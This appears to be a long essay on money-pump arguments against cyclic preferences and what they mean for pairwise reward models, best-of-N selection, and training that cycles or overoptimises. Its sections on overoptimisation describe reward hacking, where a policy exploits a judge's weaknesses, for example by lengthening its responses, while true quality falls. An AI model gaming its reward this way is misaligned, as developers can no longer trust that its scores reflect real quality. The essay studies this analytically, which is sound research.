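An agent with cyclic preferences can make a plan and still be money-pumped if she doesn't predict whether she will keep to it. Suppose she considers all four possible endings (A, A⁻, B and C) and excludes an ending only if another one beats it and also beats everything it beats. This rule excludes A⁻, because A beats both A⁻ and B, the only ending A⁻ beats. The rule allows her to plan to accept two trades and stop at B. But once she has B, A is no longer available, so the same rule lets her pay for A⁻.

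Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that a more persistent exploiter can defeat backward induction. Say the dean makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer that she refuses. She would always accept the last one, since it gives her something she prefers to what she has:

| First two answers | She then holds | She ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept | B | A⁻ |
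| Accept, refuse | C | B |
| Refuse, accept | C | B |
| Refuse, refuse | A | C |

If she accepts the first offer, she then chooses between A⁻ and B, and takes A⁻. If she refuses it, she then chooses between B and C, and takes B. Her first choice is therefore between A⁻ and B, and she takes A⁻ knowing that she will lose $20.

The weak point is her assumption that she would choose rationally after a mistake. If accepting every offer is rational, she can reach the last row of the table only by irrationally refusing twice. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), points out that two such refusals look more like a disposition than a slip, so she may have no reason to expect a sensible third choice. Gustafsson gives a version in which such doubts save her money. Suppose she predicts that accepting the first offer would lead to a further mistake and leave her with C, whereas refusing would get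 her B. She prefers B, so she refuses. Accepting would then be a mistake, so her prediction concerns only what she would do after making one.

Dougherty's own pump avoids backward induction. In his example, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. A vendor offers her strawberry for her vanilla plus a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. She prefers to make each trade whatever she does about the other two, so she makes all three and ends with the same three pints and less money. The pump only works if her preferences between flavours don't depend on how many pints she has, and if one choice doesn't influence the next. She must also be able to have all the options at once, which excludes the candidate's three contracts.

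### The upfront pump

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) solves the problem by moving the charge to the beginning. The candidate holds A. The dean first offers her A⁻, which means she keeps A but pays him $20. If she refuses, he offers her B in exchange for A. If she refuses that too, he offers her C for A. The dealing stops as soon as she accepts an offer.

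Starting from the last offer, her reasoning runs as follows:

| Offer | Accepting gets her | Refusing gets her | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accept |
| Second: B for A | B | C, through the third offer | Accept |
| First: A⁻ for A | A⁻ | B, through the second offer | Accept |

She accepts the first offer and pays $20 to keep a contract she could have kept by saying no three times. The dean never has to hand over B or C.

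Every choice in the last column ends the trading, so this pump requires less trust in her future self. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove the result by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. She would then face the second offer still rational and still confident in her rationality. Suppose it were rational to refuse that one too. She would expect to take C at the third offer, but she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer cannot be rational. She would therefore take B. But she prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing the first offer cannot be rational either. The proof never relies on what she would do after an irrational choice.

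The scheme extends to cycles of any length, with one more offer for each extra option. The dean can also use it to take more money from her. Suppose that, whatever two neighbouring options in the cycle cost, she will pay a cent more for the one she prefers. The dean can then announce a series of 100,000,002 offers that starts with A for $1,000,000.02 and goes repeatedly through A, B and C, with the price falling by a cent each time, until it ends with C for one cent. She accepts the first offer. It is hard to imagine anyone's preferences staying that steady at such prices, especially on a salary of $5,000, but the $20 version doesn't require them to.

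### What the argument assumes

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson sets out the premises. In plain terms they are these:

- The agent uses backward induction wherever it can arrive without having chosen irrationally.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Anyone who prefers A to B prefers it by some margin, so there is some loss small enough that they would still prefer A with the loss to B.
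- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, and not on earlier offers.
- The series of offers is possible for the options in question.

The result extends to people who never meet such a dean if we also assume that preferences which force an irrational choice in one possible situation are irrational in all situations.

The margin stops the candidate from escaping by preferring never to pay. The online essay *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that arbitrarily small payments need not exist, so someone might prefer A to B by less than the value of the smallest coin. The exploiter could instead offer a lottery in which she loses the coin with a small probability, but the essay replies that arbitrarily small probabilities need not exist either, because there has to be a physical way to produce them. Gustafsson's premise requires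 only that a slightly worse version of A be possible, so a shortage of small coins doesn't refute it. The objection still matters for whether a real exploiter could collect.

The possibility premise can also be disputed. If we redescribe the options so that "A when C was on offer" counts as a different option from A, the dean's offers can become impossible to arrange.

Another worry is that the argument would also count against preferring more money to less. An agent could face an endless series of offers, each of which gives her more money. She can stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must return it all and pay a fee. Preferring more money to less seems to require her to accept every offer, and so to lose money. Gustafsson replies that backward induction prevents this. If she were required to accept every offer, accepting the first would lead to a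 loss, so she should refuse it, which contradicts the assumption. She still has to forgo some sure gain, because wherever she stops, she could have had more. Gustafsson therefore treats being exploited as a sign of irrationality, but doesn't treat every failure to take a sure gain as one.

One might also say that the candidate does nothing wrong in the upfront pump. She cannot make her later self refuse C, so she cannot keep A for free, and paying $20 to avoid B is then sensible. Gustafsson agrees that her first choice is rational given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why she cannot rely on herself to keep A.

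### Memory, resolve and self-regulation

The premise that only reachable outcomes matter has drawn the most resistance, because it seems to forbid the agent from using her memory. In the three-trade version, an agent who remembers that she started with A can refuse to buy it back at the third offer and keep B. Gustafsson would call this honouring a sunk cost. She can no longer have A without paying, so her choice is between A⁻ and B, and she has picked the one she herself considers worse.

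Memory does not help her against the upfront pump, because she pays at the first offer, when she has nothing to remember. She could follow a rule never to accept an offer that would leave her paying for what she had. But if she refuses A⁻ and then goes back to choosing by her preferences, she takes B at the second offer, and she likes B less than A⁻. To keep A for free, she must refuse both B and then C at the third offer, even though by then she prefers C to A, no further offers are coming, and nobody can exploit her any more.

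Edward McClennen defended this kind of steadfastness in 1990, calling it resolute choice. A resolute candidate decides at the start to refuse everything, and then does so. Gustafsson distinguishes several interpretations of resolute choice and objects to each.

She might refuse C even though she still prefers it to A. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because her preferences already include everything she cares about. Keeping to the plan does leave her better off than having no plan, since she would then have paid for A⁻. But that comparison is no longer relevant by the third offer, when refusing only gives her A instead of C.

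She might instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she no longer wants C. But then she escapes the pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, which concedes the argument. Or adopting the plan might make her unable to accept C. Gustafsson doubts that plans work like that, and adds that a way of binding herself would be an option that the dean's set-up doesn't include. If the dean did include it, he could attach a cost high enough to make it unattractive.

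She might also care about keeping to her plans, either as a separate preference or as part of what she counts as an outcome. Gustafsson asks why she should, once her reasons for making the plan no longer apply. In the mildest version, she keeps to a plan only when she doesn't prefer to abandon it. That doesn't help her here, because at the third offer she does prefer to abandon it.

These replies are convincing against every version of resolute choice except the plain one, in which she does what she said she would do. The two sides disagree about whether to assess each choice on its own, in which case refusing C is a mistake, or how she fares over the whole series, in which case she has cyclic preferences and loses nothing. Even Rabinowicz, who built the money pump that works against agents with foresight, accepts in *Money Pump with Foresight* that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser,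 and he questions whether exploitability must count as proof of irrationality. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave that question open in their joint paper.

Self-regulation is a weaker requirement. The agent must avoid, where she can, any step that might lead to an ending she would not have picked from the full list at the start. The rule for choosing among all four endings excluded A⁻, so a self-regulating agent turns down the first offer. Gustafsson's main objection is that the proof by contradiction still applies to her, because she knows that refusing will get her B, and she prefers A⁻ to B.

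He also designs a pump for her. She holds a ticket that will give her A, B or C with equal probability. The dean offers to leave her alone if she pays him, say, $1 now. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer to swap the contract she drew for the one she prefers to it, for, say, $2. She would accept that trade whatever she drew, so refusing now gives her the same one-third chances of A, B and C, less $2. Neither option is as good as keeping the ticket for free, so she cannot avoid both by self-regulation, and she pays the $1.

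Gustafsson (2013) argues that the exploiter is only a dramatic device. If the candidate has to choose from A, B and C at once, she will prefer another option to whichever she picks, and that is already a defect. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, answers that her preferences between pairs don't determine what she prefers when she sees all three. She might pick at random, or judge the three together in some other way, and be satisfied with the result. Some of Butler and Pogrebna's students seem to have done something similar when they ranked three lotteries together. Without an exploiter, the argument needs an extra assumption linking choices from pairs to choices from larger sets.

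### Intransitivity without a cycle

All these pumps need a strict preference at every step, which the coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups doesn't have. Suppose A is the least sweet of three cups from the row, B is the sweetest and C is in between, and the drinker prefers A to B but cannot tell C from either. In the upfront pump, the drinker might take either A or C at the third offer. Both are at least as good as B, and A is better, so refusing the second offer is safe. Refusing the first is safe too, and the drinker keeps both the coffee and the money.

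One way to extend the argument is to break the ties with a small loss. The drinker prefers A to B by some margin, so A⁻, which is A with a small loss, is still better than B. C is as good as A, so it should be better than A⁻. By the same reasoning, some C⁻ is still better than A⁻, and B, which is as good as C, should be better than C⁻. A⁻ then beats B, B beats C⁻, and C⁻ beats A⁻, which is a strict cycle that the upfront pump can exploit.

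Gustafsson concedes that the step from "C is as good as A" to "C is better than A⁻" itself assumes a limited form of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, where neither option is preferred and slightly improving one doesn't make it preferred. He has a separate money pump for preferential gaps.

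The threshold rule that grew out of Luce's work shows how much the tie-breaking assumes. Under this rule, an agent prefers one option to another only if its utility is more than δ higher. C is within δ of both A and B, so A can be at most 2δ above B. But the agent can prefer A to A⁻ and A⁻ to B only if A is more than 2δ above B. If the same threshold covers money and coffee together, no charge is both large enough for the drinker to mind and small enough to leave A⁻ preferable to B. The pump works only on someone who is more sensitive to small sums of money than to small differences in coffee.

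In 2010 Gustafsson proposed a way round this that turns the three options into three lotteries. Exactly one of three events will happen, and the lotteries pay out as follows:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A | B | C |
| Lottery 2 | B | C | A |
| Lottery 3 | C | A | B |

The argument uses a dominance principle, which says that one lottery is better than another if it is at least as good in every event and better in some event with positive probability. Lottery 1 is better than lottery 2 because it gives A instead of B in event 1 and something equally good in the other two events. Lottery 2 is better than lottery 3 because of event 3, and lottery 3 is better than lottery 1 because of event 2. The drinker now has a strict cycle of preferences between lotteries, and the upfront pump works on strict cycles.

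Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle but doubts that it always applies, because the probabilities are the agent's own. If the drinker considers event 1 impossible, lottery 1 loses its only advantage over lottery 2 and the strict cycle disappears. An exploiter can bring a roulette wheel, but the drinker need not believe what the exploiter says about it.

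Mongin's deeper objection is that preferences can depend on which event occurs. Suppose a rock climber is choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso for next year. If he is in excellent form, he will find all three equally dull, and if he is in poor form, he will find them equally horrible. If his form is fair, he will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of them. If the three events are his three states of form, he has only one strict preference, and Mongin shows that the lotteries require three. He concludes that Gustafsson's argument is valid but limited in scope.

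One possible repair is to let the colour on a roulette wheel decide the payout, since the climber doesn't care about colours. Mongin rejects this because each colour would still cover three states of form, in which the climber's preferences differ. But one can apply dominance to the nine combinations of colour and form. When his form is fair, the climber has a strict preference under each of the three colours, and he is indifferent in the other six combinations. This restores the cycle as long as he thinks all three combinations with fair form are possible. Mongin's objection therefore applies to fewer people than he suggests, mainly those who rule out one of the events and those who care about the outcome of whatever device the exploiter brings.

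The dominance principle is easier to doubt when preferences are intransitive. If the three events are equally likely, each lottery gives a one-third chance of each of A, B and C. A drinker who considers only these chances will be indifferent between the lotteries and will not pay to exchange one for another.

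## What exploitation could mean for a reward model

The candidate in the dean's office holds a contract, cares about money and faces a series of offers. A reward model doesn't own things, trade or care about money, so it can't be exploited the way the candidate can, even if it is a pairwise preference model whose outputs form a cycle. Any loss falls on whoever uses those outputs to make choices.

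### Who holds what, and who pays

A money pump needs an agent with something to trade, a loss that the agent cares about, and a series of choices where each choice sets up the next.

| | Something to swap | Cost | Linked choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | Nothing at work | Her time, for which she earns a wage | No |
| A pool of annotators | No shared holdings | The same | No |
| A pairwise model used to select responses | The best response so far | Computing, at the developer's expense | Yes, within one selection |
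| A policy trained on that model | Its current behaviour | Computing and new comparisons, at the developer's expense | Yes, across rounds of training |

An annotator might be money-pumped when she trades for herself. But when she picks A over B for a label, she doesn't receive A or give up B, and her answer doesn't normally decide which pair she sees next. A pool of annotators would become exploitable if its members shared a budget and voted on trades, but they don't.

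Selection and training come closer to exploitation, because both keep something and replace it when a comparison favours an alternative. But the comparison doesn't take any cost into account. Gustafsson argues against knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free, whereas the preference model compares A with B without deducting the electricity bill from A. The developer pays that bill and may have no cyclic preferences.

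### Selection that depends on the order

A common use of a preference model is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the preference model picks one. With a pairwise model, someone has to decide which responses to compare. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a procedure that shuffles the responses, compares the first two, and then compares the winner with the next response until the end of the list. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a knockout bracket. With three responses the two procedures are the same, because two responses are compared first and the winner is compared with the third.

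The table applies this to the running cycle (A over B 80%, B over C 70%, C over A 60%). It shows which response wins the knockout if the majority favourite wins every comparison, and how often each response wins if a single verdict, sampled at those rates, decides each comparison.

| First comparison | Enters last | Winner by majority | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | C | 32% | 14% | 54% |
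| B and C | A | A | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| C and A | B | B | 32% | 50% | 18% |

When majority verdicts decide each comparison, the response left out of the first one always wins, so the same three responses to the same prompt can produce three different winners. This is a fault, but it is not a money pump, because the procedure never returns to a response it has discarded.

Order can also matter without a cycle. If a single verdict decides each comparison, at the transitive win rates from the Bradley-Terry fit, A wins 60% of the time when it enters last and 36% when it doesn't. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority removes that effect, since A then beats both rivals in any order. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes this kind of majority voting. But when there is a cycle, majority voting increases the effect of order. A's chance of winning goes from 68% or 32%, depending on the order,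 to 100% or 0%.

The cycle also has to be at the top to do harm. If a fourth response beats A, B and C, it wins any knockout decided by majority verdicts.

Someone who controls the order could exploit this. Computer scientists call it the tournament fixing problem, which *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* (2026) defines as deciding, given who beats whom and a favourite player, whether some seeding lets the favourite win the knockout. In a three-way cycle, every player can win under some seeding. But the exploiter has to know the verdicts and arrange the bracket, and a random shuffle prevents them from arranging it. The winner then depends on chance, and single verdicts select A 44% of the time, B 26% and C 30%.

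In a round-robin, every response meets every other, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the pairings. Xu and colleagues rank their 20 models this way, fitting Bradley-Terry to the results. This requires 190 pairings, while a knockout needs 19. If a developer records only the majority verdict for each pair, a round-robin leaves the three responses in the running example's cycle tied, because each has one win and one loss.

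### Training that goes round in circles

Unlike a knockout tournament, training can return to its starting point. Suppose a policy always gives response A, and a developer repeatedly retrains it to give whichever response most often beats its current one. The policy switches first to C, which beats A 60% of the time, then to B, which beats C 70% of the time, and then back to A, which beats B 80% of the time. Each round improves on the last, but after three rounds the developer has paid for the training and has the original policy again.

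This resembles the candidate's three trades, each judged on its own. The candidate could escape that version by looking ahead, but a training update cannot look ahead, so the simple version is enough. The upfront pump, which exploits an agent's foresight, has no counterpart here. One important difference is that the candidate had to buy A back, whereas a developer who saved the original policy can reload it for free and loses only the cost of the training.

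The developer does have to notice the problem, and a team that compares each version only with the previous one will see three wins in a row. Comparing the original policy with the one produced after two rounds would reveal the problem, because B loses to A in 80% of comparisons.

Real training methods move more gradually. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse repeated use of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that works from win rates and doesn't assume Bradley-Terry. In the simplest case, each round compares responses with those of the current policy π_t and penalises distance from a fixed reference model:

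π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π_t) / β)

Here P(y beats π_t) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from the current policy, and β is the weight of the KL penalty, as before. As β approaches zero, the policy jumps to the response with the highest win rate, as in the example above.

Chen and colleagues study a cycle in which each of three responses beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and the reference gives all three equal probability. An even mix is then a fixed point, but a policy that starts close to it will oscillate and never settle if

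α² + (aλ/β)² / 3 > 1

The parameter α is 0 if the reference model stays fixed and 1 if the developer replaces it with the latest policy every round. The parameter λ is the share of comparison responses that come from the current policy rather than a fixed source. For a cycle with 70% win rates, a is 0.2. With a fixed reference and all responses from the current policy, oscillation begins when β falls below 0.115. Drawing half the responses from the fixed source halves that threshold. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest policy every round, no value of β prevents oscillation.

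They also prove a condition under which training converges from any starting point. For the running cycle, with a fixed reference and λ = 1, this guarantees convergence for any β above about 0.19. Training on cyclic preferences can therefore still converge, and whether it does depends largely on the developer's settings.

Chen and colleagues ran simulations using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score individual responses on several attributes. They took four responses to a prompt, chose an attribute at random for each pair, and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. This produced 118 sets of preferences with cycles. Oscillation generally grew as α or λ/β increased, though some sets were much more prone to it than others. Because the cycles come from changing the attribute from pair to pair, the experiment shows what training would do with such preferences but provides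 little evidence of how common they are. The simulations also update the probabilities of four responses directly, which is far simpler than training a language model.

In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on a cycle of three responses with win rates of 90%, 90% and 80%. Every method had plenty of samples and started from a policy that gave the three responses 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. Iterative DPO, which collects new comparisons from each policy and trains again, jumped between policies that each gave one response almost every time. Iterative IPO and self-play preference optimisation moved round the cycle more smoothly but didn't settle. Other methods settle, including COMAL, which aims for an equilibrium policy, a mix of responses that no response beats more than half the time.

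The evidence from actual language models is weaker. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, for up to 42 rounds, with a pairwise preference model as the judge. Iterative IPO improved fastest at first, then fell behind the other iterative methods while its responses quickly grew longer. They took this as a sign of instability. The growing length looks more like a policy exploiting a weakness in its judge than a cycle. Nothing shows the policy returning to earlier behaviour, as it would in a cycle, and the best versions from the iterative methods form a clear ranking when compared with one another.

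Each round in their runs took about five hours on eight graphics processors, so a three-step cycle back to the starting point would waste about 15 hours. The supplier of the processors would profit, but would not have made any of the dean's offers.

### Overoptimisation needs no cycle

Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, usually say that a policy exploits a reward model when it finds responses that the model scores too highly, so that its score rises while the quality of its responses falls. They call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

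Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, and a scalar reward model agrees except that it gives D the highest score. Its ranking of D, A, B, C is transitive, but a policy trained on it moves to D, the worst response, and stays there. Making a reward model transitive removes one way for training to cycle, but doesn't stop a policy from settling on a bad response that the model scores too highly.

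Not every error in a reward model leads to exploitation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but they still rank the responses correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring response does no damage. Errors matter when they favour the responses that training pushes towards.

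*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured the effect with rubrics, which are lists of criteria. A rubric gives each response its own score, so it cannot produce a cycle. In a run on medical questions, a more trusted "gold" score rose to 31.2% by about step 240, while the proxy score that stood in for it kept climbing to 72%. The gold score then declined, and by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

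Learned scalar models have the same weakness. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained scalar reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. Both the teacher and its students were transitive. Their theory and experiments suggest that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

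√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Once K passes the level that the data can support, further optimisation risks chasing the reward model's errors. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 300,000 comparisons, the size of their largest dataset, to three million would raise √log M by only 9%.

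When a policy is trained with a pairwise judge, a decline in the quality of its output could come from overoptimisation or from cycling. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using pairwise judges, then rated the policies with a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. One policy, whose judge reasoned before each verdict, peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size tested, but policies trained with judges that answered directly reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. High accuracy on a fixed test evidently does not prevent a policy from exploiting a judge's weaknesses.

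One could tell the two causes apart by using the training judge to compare late versions of the policy with early ones. If the policy is cycling, the judge will prefer some earlier version, as it prefers A to B in the example above. If the policy is overoptimising, the judge will prefer the latest version, and only the outside measure will rank an earlier one higher. The test needs raw win rates between versions rather than Elo ratings, because Raychev and colleagues obtain the ratings from a Bradley-Terry fit, which cannot represent a cycle.

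### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The dean may be unable to exploit a reward model, but developers use reward models to build agents, and an agent can own things. According to a well-known argument, sufficiently advanced AI would have no cyclic preferences. The philosopher Adam Bales reconstructs this argument as three claims and rejects all of them. The first is that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. The second is that avoiding exploitation requires acting as if to maximise expected utility, which means weighting the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. The third is that knowing an AI acts this way lets us predict what it will do.

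To argue against the claim that AI will avoid exploitation, Bales weighs the benefits of consistency against the resources it requires. Being exploitable does harm only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the goods to offer. Such a person could often use fraud, threats or superior information instead, which also work on perfectly consistent agents. Consistency also takes effort that could go into something else, such as better financial reasoning, and maximising expected utility exactly can require an impossible amount of computation. Bales points out that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles, yet they survive in ruthless markets.

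Losing a preference can also be bad by the agent's own standards. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that differs only in preferring A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI would regard as paying to make things worse. A developer who fits Bradley-Terry to the cycle in the running example is in a similar position, because training then moves the policy towards A although most annotators prefer C to A.

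The link to expected utility fails for a more technical reason. The standard theorems require preferences to satisfy four conditions, and nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate one of them, continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires it to accept some gamble between A and C in place of B, provided the chance of C is small enough. An agent that violates this condition may pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of C, and the same penny to avoid a chance a thousand times smaller. This may be foolish, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. The gap doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences, because there is a money pump against violations of transitivity.

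Bales argues that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back seems to have cyclic preferences. But they could be maximising expected utility if they value a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Ruling this out requires knowing something about what the agent values, and predictions may depend mostly on that knowledge rather than on the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility.

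Despite these objections, Bales accepts the more modest claim that the risk of exploitation may push AI towards consistency in the situations it meets often, especially where somebody is likely to exploit it. It is hard to say who would exploit most reward models, but easier for an agent that trades or negotiates. For example, a company might let an agent manage its software contracts and switch whenever a pairwise preference model favours a new contract strongly enough to justify the fee. This agent has holdings, a switching cost and a series of choices, so a broker who offers contracts A, B and C could lead it from A to C to B and back to A, and collect three fees.

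The broker might also find this easier than the dean would. Learning a person's preferences in enough detail to exploit them is hard, but anyone with access to the same preference model can query it thousands of times, and every company that uses the model has the same cycle. But the company could stop this particular broker without changing the preference model, by adding a rule against paying to return to a contract it has already left.

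It is also unclear whether pressure from brokers would make an agent consistent about things they don't trade. An agent that loses money on contracts has a reason to become consistent about contracts, but its preferences among poems about a goldfish could remain cyclic, because nobody charges a fee to swap one poem for another.

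## Whether a utility function can represent the preferences

Preferences fail the representation standard when no way of assigning a number to each option fits them. This can happen without the preferences costing anyone money. How strict the standard is depends on whether the numbers have to fit the order of the options, the rates at which people choose between them, or people's choices between gambles.

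### Rankings, rewards and expected utility

On a finite set of options, a utility function can represent the preferences exactly when they are transitive and complete. Completeness means that, of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. When both conditions hold, an option's utility can be the number of options it matches or beats. If A is at least as good as B, transitivity makes A at least as good as every option that B matches or beats, so A's count is at least as high. If A is strictly better, its count is higher, because it includes A itself and B's count does not. Infinite sets can need a further condition, but a language model with a length limit has only finitely many possible responses.

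Bradley-Terry asks for more, because the difference between two rewards has to equal the log-odds of winning. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the exact condition. Take any loop of comparisons and add up the log-odds that each response beats the next. Rewards that fit the rates exactly exist if and only if the total is zero for every loop. The total has to be zero because every reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

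[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

Conversely, if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero, one can set A's reward to 0 and find any other reward by adding the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from A. The choice of chain doesn't affect the result.

Transitive preferences can fail this test. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60% of comparisons. These rates satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity. But under Bradley-Terry, the odds of 1.5 to 1 on each of the first two pairs multiply to 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C 69% of the time. Replacing the logistic function with another strictly increasing one would not remove the mismatch, because the reward gap between A and C would still be twice the gap between A and B, and A would have to beat C more often than it beats B.

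The loop condition is also very unlikely to hold by chance. Ten responses have 45 pairwise rates but only nine independent differences in reward, so 36 separate equations have to hold exactly. Some datasets satisfy them by construction. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fits exactly if, for each prompt, a developer draws the preferred response from one source and the rejected response independently from another. A developer who pairs a strong model's responses with a weak model's, and labels the strong model's as better, would get such a dataset. It would contain no cycles even if people's preferences were cyclic, because the labels don't come from people's judgments.

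In expected utility theory, the numbers assigned to outcomes must also fit choices between lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist if and only if preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Independence means that someone who prefers X to Y still prefers X when each is combined with the same chance of getting Z instead.

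A policy is a lottery over responses, and training maximises its average reward. Annotators compare single responses, so their choices don't show whether averaging is appropriate. Suppose A is a well-written medical answer, B is a clumsy but safe one, and C contains a dangerous error that some annotators miss. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C equally often, the rewards could be 2, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives B then has the same average reward as one that gives A half the time and C half the time, though few developers would swap the first policy for the second.

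Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the best response unchanged. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-N selection, but not for training with a KL penalty, where the sizes of the gaps between rewards determine how much probability each response receives.

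### How likely cycles are

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) count a reward as capturing the preferences of a pool of annotators if the majority's choice in every pair has the higher reward. They assume nothing about how rewards relate to win rates. They prove that if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle, which they call a Condorcet cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

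They then argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. Suppose at least three labelers each rank n responses, independently and with every order equally likely. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues extend this to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a weight λ. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The result holds as long as the weights stay between fixed positive bounds.

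In the theorems of *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), cycles become certain as the number of responses grows and the pool of annotators stays the same size, though the paper describes the pool as growing. Adding annotators can make cycles less likely. Under the Luce model, the probability that a labeler ranks response i above response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry model with log λ as the reward. The population's preferences therefore have no cycles and a scalar reward represents them exactly, so cycles appear only because a small panel is a noisy sample.

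For three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three labelers produces a majority cycle 2.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% if the weights are equal. With 101 labelers and the same unequal weights, the chance is below one in a million. Adding responses creates more close pairs that a small panel can get wrong, so at least one cycle becomes likely.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will not represent human preferences accurately. The Luce result supports this only if the panel is the group whose preferences matter, as a committee of three specialists might be. If the panel stands in for a larger public, a reward model that leaves out the panel's cycles describes the public better than one that reproduces them.

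Liu and colleagues also calculated how often lasting disagreement produces a majority cycle in a pool of any size. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. When they drew the share of people holding each ranking at random, about 6% of draws produced a cycle. This figure is not a result of small samples, but it assumes that every division of opinion is equally likely. If most people in the pool share a ranking, no majority cycle can occur.

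### Separating the scalar and cyclic components

Rates that fail the loop condition may still be close to meeting it. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced a way to measure how close. It uses least squares to find the rewards whose differences best fit the observed log-odds. The differences between these rewards form the scalar component, and the remainder is the cyclic component. With three equally weighted pairs, each pair's cyclic component is a third of the loop total.

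In the running cycle, the log-odds add up to 2.639, so the cyclic component is 0.880 on each pair:

| Pair | Log-odds | Scalar component | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.386 | 0.507 | 0.880 |
| B over C | 0.847 | −0.032 | 0.880 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.474 | 0.880 |

The scalar column puts A first and B and C almost level, much as the maximum-likelihood fit did. The squares of the two components add up to the squares of the log-odds, which total 2.80. The cyclic component accounts for 2.32 of that, or about 83%.

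Preferences can have a cyclic component without forming a majority cycle. The three pairs at 60% have a cyclic component of 0.135 on each pair, which is 11% of the squared total. A majority cycle occurs only when the cyclic component is large enough to outweigh the scalar component on every pair where the two conflict. In the running cycle, they conflict on B against C and on C against A, and the cyclic component of 0.880 outweighs the scalar component on both.

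Xing also calculates how much ignoring the cyclic component increases the loss. When win rates are close to 50%, the best scalar reward's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about one eighth of the average squared cyclic component. For the running cycle, this rule gives an excess of 0.097, compared with a true excess of 0.085, so it works tolerably well even with a win rate of 80%.

Xing measured the cyclic component in human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the squared total. In votes simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, where any cyclic component is noise, it averaged 2.5%, and about 1% of simulations reached 4.2%.

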